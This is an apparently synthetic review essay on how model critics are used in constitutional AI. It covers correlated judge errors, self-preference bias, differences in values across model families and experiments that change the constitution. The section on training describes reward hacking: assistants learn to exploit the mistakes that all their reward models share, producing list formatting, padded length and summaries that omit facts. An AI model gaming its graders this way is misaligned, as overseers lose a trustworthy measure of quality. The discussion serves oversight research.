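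Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions by luck, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

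where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. The measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. The trend was stronger in models that developers had trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

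Similarity between models affects how they judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

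Kim and colleagues describe how a judge that grades against its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and marks down a model that is right where the judge is wrong. A critic from another family can therefore miss a fault for the same reason that the model made it, and an assistant trained on the critic's verdicts would learn that the fault is acceptable.

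### Panels of late-2026 models

If errors become more alike as models improve, new panels should do no better than old ones. The latest evidence is from October 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their companies' cheaper and faster models. The models applied written criteria to chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated. This task is closer to constitutional critique than a multiple-choice exam is, because the judge has to interpret each criterion's wording.

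The comparison also included two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite this difference in design, the three language models shared most of the decision models' confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of graded ratings, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same texts. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive language models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's.

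On each of the seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. No panel that pooled their verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test the companies' flagship models, so panels of the strongest critics might behave differently, though the trend with capability gives no reason to expect that.

The one clear exception was on learners' essays, where the Decider gave exactly the human rating 47% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the language models and 13% for Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch don't explain this. The Decider's developers trained it mostly on a large collection of labelled datasets, which may have taught it rating habits that the others lacked. If so, this data made more difference than the company or the design.

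The shared errors may also have a simpler cause than shared training. The human raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions, whereas the models saw only a short version of the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the models may have lacked conventions that the raters knew, such as when an essay deserves the top grade. A constitution also leaves out conventions. Critics from five companies might all read "harmful" the same way because nothing in the text suggests another reading. In that case, clarifying the principle might change more than adding a sixth critic would.

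### When a second model helps

Most of these tests ask each model to choose one answer and then count the votes. A critic in a self-critique loop usually looks for faults instead. Two critics' lists of faults can be combined, so a second critic is useful whenever it finds a fault that the first one missed, even if their errors are strongly correlated.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by one model with reviews by two, using 30 Korean texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%), which is 14 percentage points fewer (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

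GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In the main comparison, it found 64 errors on its own and the fresh session of Claude found 56. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 texts for which both had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of about 4 points is not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from using a different model and how much from using a more capable one.

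Like the studies of correlated errors, the overlap between the two reviewers suggests that models from different families tend to miss the same errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them, 35 of which both found. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. Two sessions of the same model overlapped more, sharing an average of 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model. Gemini was the most different reviewer, but it did worse than Claude alone on a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, so a developer who chose critics only for their difference could end up with bad ones.

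On code, Claude reviewed its own work better than any other model did, but on tutorials, every arrangement with a non-Claude reviewer beat every arrangement with Claude alone. Non-Claude reviewers also raised a distinctive false alarm, reporting that a real tool or feature did not exist, perhaps because it was absent from their training data. In a critique loop, an assistant might learn from such critiques to delete correct information.

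Song's estimates are uncertain. The three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 planted errors, and the headline result uses the best of them. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found between 45% and 57% of the errors. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, so Song treats them as unverified.

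Goel and colleagues provide independent support for mixing critic models. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models had differed more before training. This relation persisted, though much more weakly, after they controlled for the gap in accuracy. Of the evidence here, this experiment comes closest to training an assistant on another model's verdicts, although it used labels rather than critiques. It suggests that training can pass on real differences between two models.

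### When a critic favours its own text

Replacing the critic could also help if models go easy on their own writing. This is hard to test because a good model may prefer its own answer when that answer really is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 requests and two other models score every answer. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, with each pair shown in both orders. They counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

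Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. A model that criticises itself may be too lenient or too harsh, and a developer cannot know which without testing it. Among models with a pronounced bias, having the judges compare the two answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced it by about a third on average.

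The result depends on which answers count as equal in quality, which two AI judges decided. If the judges missed some merit in a model's answers, that model's justified preference for its own answers would look like bias. Three human experts checked deliberately difficult cases, and their groupings matched the judges' for 80% of pairs.

A model seems no more likely than other models to reject a correction to its own draft when a program can verify the correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave four mid-tier models tasks with simple rules, such as writing only in capitals. For 85 drafts that broke a rule, they offered an edit that a program had confirmed as a repair. The models rejected 15% of the edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20% of the edits to the same drafts. The difference could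 be due to chance, and with so few drafts Guey and Bougault cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. In the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it cited a flaw in the edit 38 times and a preference for the original only once.

The two studies are compatible if self-preference appears mainly when the judgment is subjective. Constitutional critique is largely subjective, since no program can confirm that a revision is less harmful. Guey and Bougault also cite earlier work in which repeated self-refinement amplified the bias, which is a reason to worry about critique loops with several rounds.

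In the second stage of constitutional AI, the assistant writes both of the answers that the critic compares, so a critic that favours its own writing would have no reason to prefer either. The critic could still prefer the answer closer to its own style. Goel and colleagues found this preference across model families, so changing the critic would change which style it rewards without making the comparison neutral.

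### What training does to shared errors

So far the judged answers have been fixed, and an error that nine judges share on 5% of cases does damage only in those cases. But during training, the assistant learns from the judge's scores. Answers that exploit a mistake in the judge score highly, so the assistant learns to produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether a group of judges could prevent reward hacking. Their judges were reward models, which score answers as the preference model in constitutional AI does. The researchers pretrained a small language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same ratings. They could then compare groups of five judges that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning with groups of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

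Groups of reward models did better than single ones, and differences in pretraining helped more than differences in fine-tuning. In one test, a reward model or a group picked the best of many summaries, and a larger model compared that pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model rated the pick better in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for a group with shared pretraining, and 90% for a group with separate pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants on the scores, groups with separate pretraining were also the least likely to produce an assistant whose score rose while its real quality fell.

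Combining reward models did not stop reward hacking altogether. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data, because all the reward models scored lists highly. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models scored quality. When they scored factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the answers far from those that people rated, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

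Measurements on fixed answers probably overestimate how well a mixed panel of critics works. Averaging the critics' judgments cancels mistakes that only one critic makes, so an assistant gains less by exploiting them. The mistakes that all the critics share then become the easiest to exploit.

Later researchers made groups of reward models cheaper by training only a small set of extra weights for each member or by averaging the members' weights into one model. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, these versions all start from the same pretrained model, so they lose the differences in pretraining that had helped most. Critics from separate companies would differ more than five models trained with the same recipe on the same text, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that they would still share many mistakes that training could exploit.

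### Criticism without an answer key

All of these measurements need a standard for which answers are wrong. In most of the studies, that standard is an answer key, a program or a planted error. Kohli instead compares the judges with the majority view of 100 people. Those people often disagreed, so a judge's "error" may be a reading that 40 of them shared. Ambiguity does not explain the result, though, because the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

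Moral criticism often has no standard for checking verdicts, so researchers can measure how strongly critics' verdicts are correlated, but not whether critics who agree share a mistake or a sound judgment. Condorcet's jury theorem also doesn't apply unless there is a right answer that each critic finds more often than not.

Critics' moral verdicts may also be more or less alike than the errors in these studies. Companies decide for themselves how their models should behave, which could make the models differ more over refusals than over logic. But models that learnt from similar text and similar raters could agree more about values than about difficult exam questions, where chance differences in training may determine which wrong option a model picks. The figure of about two votes in nine is therefore weak evidence of how many moral views a mixed panel contains. Finding that out requires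 comparing the critics' values with each other and with those of people who disagree.

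## Do different model families hold different values?

Model families seem to agree on which values matter most in general but differ on which should give way in a particular case. In one study, ten models from American and Chinese companies had almost identical priorities when averaged over many dilemmas. In another, twelve models diverged widely on more than 70,000 individual requests that researchers wrote to set one value against another.

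### Ten models with nearly the same priorities

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 wrote possible responses to each post, one for each of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, tradition, security and benevolence. In one post, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She could insist on her position as a parent, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on her son's enjoyment, or remind her ex-partner of the family's traditions. Huang and colleagues arranged the responses into 15,000 four-option questions and put them to five American and five Chinese models.

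The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values, then correlated the resulting profiles. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 people born and living in the United States, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

A profile records how often a model chooses a value but not in which cases. Suppose two models face the same 100 dilemmas between security and self-direction, and each chooses self-direction 60 times. If one does so in the first 60 dilemmas and the other in the last 60, their profiles are identical, yet they agree on only 20 dilemmas. Correlation also ignores how strong the preferences are. If a model chooses power slightly less often than chance and benevolence slightly more often, its profile can correlate perfectly with that of a model with much stronger preferences in the same directions. Two models whose profiles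 have a correlation near 1 could therefore still give the mother different advice.

The human range also exaggerates the contrast. Each person answered about 107 questions, so each value came up about 43 times. Someone who would choose a value a quarter of the time in the long run could choose it 15% or 35% of the time by chance. Chance hardly affects the models' profiles, most of which rest on 75,000 answers. The human range also gives the extremes of 1,081 pairs of people, compared with 45 pairs of models. People probably do differ more than the models, but a fairer comparison would give each model the same short questionnaire.

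The average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the models. On this measure, the models had roughly the same priorities as the people did as a group. But the models varied less, and no two of them had nearly opposite priorities, as some of the people did. Part of the match may come from how the options were worded. If the response written to represent power usually sounds overbearing, both people and models will avoid it, regardless of how much they value power.

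Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire with direct questions about values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an average correlation of 0.70 with those of the other models, while every other pair of models exceeded 0.85. Yet in the dilemmas, Gemini's profile matched the rest. The models' questionnaire answers correlated with the values they chose in the dilemmas at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for people. A developer who added Gemini to a panel because of its questionnaire answers might therefore gain very little variety in how the panel handles dilemmas.

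### The dispute over an artificial hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what models write without being given options. They took 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They compared answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, at 0.81, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may offer less diversity than its size suggests.

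As a baseline for these numbers, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method used to identify the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original data. Jiang and colleagues had taken similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some excess similarity remains.

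However, the 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of how much a single model repeats itself. The nearest comparison for similarity between models sets their averages of 0.71 to 0.82 against the 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas. This comparison is rough because it mixes different sets of models and requests, but it suggests that some pairs of models give answers hardly more alike than answers expressing different ideas, while other pairs are clearly more alike.

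The original data also lack a human baseline. Of the models' metaphors about time, 90% compared it to a river, but people have used that comparison since Heraclitus and might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and they leave open whether one exists. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* likewise calls the comparison with unrelated requests a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

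Similar metaphors are weak evidence of similar values. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to critics, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings of each of several hundred answers and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores correlated less closely with the average human rating for answers on which people disagreed. Critics may be least reliable where people's values diverge, but a narrower range of average ratings could also explain the result. When people disagree about an answer, its average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, and this narrowing would lower the correlation even if the critics judged these answers as well as any others.

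### Requests that force a choice

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for disagreement between models. They drew 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The assistant must choose between doing the task as asked and serving the company's interests. After allowing for near-duplicates, they had more than 300,000 requests.

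Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored every answer on it. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the twelve scores was at least 1.5. If half the models scored 2 and half scored 5, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

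These figures are about 73% and 23% of the requests, but they do not show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to make models disagree. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), models from five companies all gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios, which included classic trolley problems and current policy dilemmas.

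On the other 21 scenarios, Madur found agreement close to chance, largely because the scenarios were selected to have at least one dissenter. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, which means the models split four against one on about 15 scenarios and three against two on about six. So even when the models disagreed, there was usually only one dissenter. When Madur switched on the models' reasoning modes, the average rose to 6.7 pairs. Some of the rise may be chance, because Madur had picked scenarios on which the models disagreed with reasoning off, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

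Models from the same developer can also give different answers. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues were left with 26,295 on which the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, and 20,790 on which the five Claude models did. A developer who wants different critics may therefore find some of them in the same family.

The values that models expressed also differed by developer. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's answers apart, and sorted these into 26 groups. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by developer, although some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. This method emphasises differences because it ignores what the answers have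 in common.

### One text and three readings

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles constitutional critique. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Three models read it and judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied. Claude 4 Sonnet found a possible problem in 48% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's own o3 in 35.5%.

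Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. If they had found fault at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on 51% to 54%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models disagreed about an answer to a parent who wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The assistant had outlined only other topics. o3 accepted this because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user asked the assistant to rewrite, in slang and emojis, a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, and the assistant declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because it considered it protective of the user's interests, whereas Claude judged that users may transform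 their own material.

Claude was stricter about helping in the first case and more permissive in the second, so the judges did not differ only in how cautious they were. After reading such cases, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the text. Some of it may be noise, since a judge may give a different verdict on a second reading. But if even half of it is stable, assistants trained on different critics' verdicts would learn different rules about omissions from the same constitution. Of the evidence on values, this gives the best reason to expect that a new critic can change the starting point.

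### Leanings by developer

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, measured how severely models judge different kinds of wrongdoing. The test draws on a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which divides moral intuitions into the foundations of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis gave 21 models from six developers 116 short scenes, most of which violate one of these foundations. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), as a national sample of Americans had done in an earlier study.

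On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. OpenAI's models were particularly lenient about disloyalty. Models tended to cluster by developer. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, generally in the same direction.

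Kirgis also found that models rank the foundations roughly as people do, but differ from people in how severe their ratings are. A correlation does not measure that difference, so the findings are compatible with the close match between people and models in Huang and colleagues' dilemmas.

OpenAI's models were unusually lenient about disloyalty. A mixed panel would dilute that leniency, especially if it included models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, which were closer to the human average. It would still keep any leniency that all the developers' models share. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Kirgis could not tell at what stage of training the differences arose.

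### Values that survive the same preference data

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) could investigate this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* because they trained models themselves. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may inherit that model's leanings. The researchers first examined ten leading reward models that other teams had built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

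Psychologists distinguish agency (individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom") from communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "family"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. In both families, the ten top-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average, but the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

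Because these ten reward models had different makers and training data, Christian and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. A reward model built from Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the original language model, and a large gap also remained between those two.

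To find where the leanings began, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. If Gemma gives an answer probability *p* and Llama gives it probability *q*, one can treat Llama as a version of Gemma that further training has rewarded for certain answers. Up to a constant, the implied reward is proportional to log(*q*/*p*). This ratio can be very large for words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average probability:

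score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*).

For example, a word with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4 scores about 0.35. A word a million times rarer in both models has the same ratio but scores almost zero. On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which had up to 70 billion parameters.

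Those models had already learnt to follow instructions, so the difference could have come from that training. But Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between agency and communion in the two small models straight after pretraining. At least part of the difference therefore predates any preference data.

In constitutional AI, the base model can influence the result through both the assistant and the preference model that scores its answers. New feedback would not change either starting point. But the experiments mainly used one-word answers and small models, so they do not show how much a preference for "Freedom" would change a critique of several paragraphs.

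### The same verdict for different reasons

Two critics may both object to helping someone get into a neighbour's wifi, one because it invades the neighbour's privacy and the other because it is illegal. They would disagree in a country where this is legal. Agreement on current cases is therefore a poor guide to agreement on new ones unless the critics also share the same reasons.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and seven models for verdicts on 500 cases from an existing collection of moral questions. For three of the collection's five parts, they also asked for reasons from a fixed list, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict of three human annotators in 88% or 89% of cases.

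The reasons matched less well. When annotators could give several reasons, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two annotators shared by the number that at least one of them chose. If a person picks harm and respect and a model picks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third. When only one reason was allowed, the researchers measured how often two annotators picked the same one.

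| Reasons | Among people | Among the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles behind "this action is wrong" (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moral principles behind a verdict on an excuse (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main status of an excuse, such as "irrelevant" (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why a treatment is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

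Machidon and colleagues stress the last column, which shows that models can agree with people's verdicts while giving different reasons. But people also gave different reasons from one another, and on the moral principles they overlapped with the models almost as much as with each other. The first two columns matter more for a mixed panel. They show that the leading models shared more of their reasons with each other than people did, even though the models came from three companies. A panel of these three models would have given less varied reasons than a panel of three human annotators, although the human figures come from only five people.

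Madur's study seems to show more variety. Each model had to name the ethical theory behind its verdict. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian (judged by overall consequences), while GPT-5.5 labelled 41% to 45% of its answers deontological (judged by duties). But these labels were not very stable. When Madur switched on reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 1% of scenarios and its label on 9%, and the label changed more often than the verdict in all five models. If a model can change its theory but keep its verdict, the label may describe the verdict without explaining it. The same doubt applies to the reasons in Machidon and colleagues' study, since a model's stated reasons need not be what produced its answer. A panel with one self-described utilitarian and one self-described deontologist may therefore be less varied than those labels suggest.

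### Where the likeness might come from

Models from different families could be alike because their developers trained them on overlapping text, similar preferences, or one another's outputs.

In Christian and colleagues' experiment, Llama and Gemma reward models began with different leanings, and training on the same preference data brought them closer together. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words like "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words like "families". This is some evidence that shared preferences can make models more alike, at least on this one dimension, but it does not show that the companies' own preference data are similar enough to have this effect. Similar preference data could explain Kirgis's finding that more capable models lean the same way, but so could other factors.

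To test the effect of overlapping training text, researchers would have to pretrain models on separate collections of text and compare their values. None of these studies did this. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies, all on the same text. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text written by other models as possible causes of the similarity they measured, but leave both to future work.

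Training on another model's outputs is common enough that its possible effect on values matters. In *Reflect-Reasoning*, for instance, models from other developers first learnt to critique from examples written by GPT-4.1. None of the studies here tested this effect directly by measuring a model's values before and after such training and checking whether they had moved towards those of the model that wrote the examples.

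The remedy depends on why model families hold similar values. If the main cause is similar preference training, a developer could create more varied critics by training them on different people's preferences. If the cause is overlapping training text, those critics might still have much in common. If models increasingly learn from one another, a varied panel could become less varied with each new generation.

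### Which questions a mixed panel would change

If a user simply wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, critics from every major developer would probably object. A mixed panel might protect the developer from one odd critic, as in the scenarios where four of Madur's models outvoted the fifth, but the self-critique loop would start from much the same place as it would with a single critic.

Suppose a landlord asks how to monitor a building's shared network after a tenant has reported fraud. Security and privacy are both legitimate concerns, and a principle against "harmful" advice does not rank them. Zhang and colleagues found that models disagreed in conflicts like this and in how they interpreted vague rules. A model from a second family could well start the self-critique loop with a different reading of the principle, and so could a second model from the same family. To check, the developer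 can have the candidate critics judge a sample of such requests before training, repeating some to measure how much each critic's own judgments vary.

Model families may also give different advice when every option is acceptable. If a student asks whether to share a flat's internet connection with friends or pay for a private one, one critic may favour independence and another friendship. The leanings of Llama and Gemma make this plausible, but none of these studies tested it on full critiques.

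A mixed panel is least likely to help where all the model families lean the same way. For example, a teenager might ask whether to report her father for using the neighbour's network. Many people would say she owes him loyalty, and some would think that settles the question. If the leniency about disloyalty that Kirgis found extends to such cases, critics from all six developers may give that loyalty less weight than these people would.

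## Does changing the constitution change where the loop ends?

If every model family gives loyalty too little weight, a developer can add a principle about loyalty to the constitution. The developer can also use several conflicting constitutions, so that no single set of principles determines the result. In experiments, a new constitution has changed a model's behaviour a lot when it contradicted what the model would otherwise do. Swapping one constitution for a similar one has had much smaller effects, and the effect of any constitution depends on which model interprets it.

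### Four ways to use several texts

Suppose a tenant asks how to reset a router that the previous tenant left locked. One constitution favours giving adults technical information, while another forbids help with a device unless its owner consents. A developer who wants to use both has at least four options.

One method is to draw a principle at random whenever the critic needs one, as Bai and colleagues did with their 16 principles. Over four revisions of an answer, each principle has about a 23% chance of being drawn at least once. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, so the principle drawn first probably matters most. With the two constitutions above, about half of the revised answers would explain the reset and half would send the tenant to the landlord. A model trained on these answers would probably give each kind about half the time, rather than a compromise between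 the two texts.

In the reinforcement learning stage, however, the same random draw favours the constitution that gives the critic more confident verdicts. Suppose the critic prefers the explanation with probability 0.9 under one constitution and 0.3 under the other. The labels then average 0.6, so the preference model scores the explanation slightly higher, and training pushes the assistant towards explaining the reset every time.

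A developer can instead merge the texts and leave the critic to resolve conflicts between their principles. Another option is to give each text its own critic and combine the verdicts afterward by some rule, which at least lets the developer see where the texts conflict. Finally, a developer can train one model per text and compare the results. This swap test on the constitution yields several assistants instead of one, but it is the only option of the four that measures how much difference the text makes.

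The 16 principles used in 2022 were too similar to test this well. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles ad hoc and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders develop better ones.

### The same training with a public text

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues took up that recommendation. The researchers came mostly from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and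 demands that no constitution could meet, such as reporting crimes.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers ranked each statement by

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

A statement scores 0.74 if 86% of each group supports it, but only 0.67 if 95% of one group and 70% of the other support it, although the average support is almost as high. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which gave them 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number of ideas to match the comparison text, the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. They then turned the statements into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

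About half of the concepts appeared in both the public constitution and Anthropic's. The public one emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described behaviour to encourage, where Anthropic's described faults to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining, the helpfulness ratings, the prompts and the random seed. The two models came out almost level on general measures:

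| Measure | Public text | Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise how often human raters preferred one model's answers to another's. With a gap of 22 points, raters prefer the higher-scoring model in about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant. It is also unclear which model did better, because their table labels the same scores "harmfulness".

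The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark measures how often a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The model with the public text had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the text's emphasis on accessibility.

All nine scores come from a single pair of models, so nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues do not report a second run with the same text, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary by chance. Using the same random seed does not solve this, because two texts produce different training labels, and the runs can then diverge for reasons that have little to do with the content of the principles.

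The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-text model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. Two of the researchers wrote this prompt and others to bring out differences between the models, so the example does not show how often users would notice a difference. On political questions, the public-text model more often withheld an opinion. This is probably why its answers were 2 to 3 points less similar than the other model's to those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

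The experiment may also understate the effect the public constitution could have. Both models were trained on the same harmful requests, and a principle about accessibility has little effect if very few of those requests involve it. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the requests to the constitution in future work.

### Does the model follow the principles in its text?

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this and tested whether a long constitution has more effect than a short one. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of them. To choose the 15, they had a Llama model apply every principle to 300 conversations and built a network linking principles that led to similar choices. They then dropped near-duplicates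 and kept the principles that were stable and well connected in the network.

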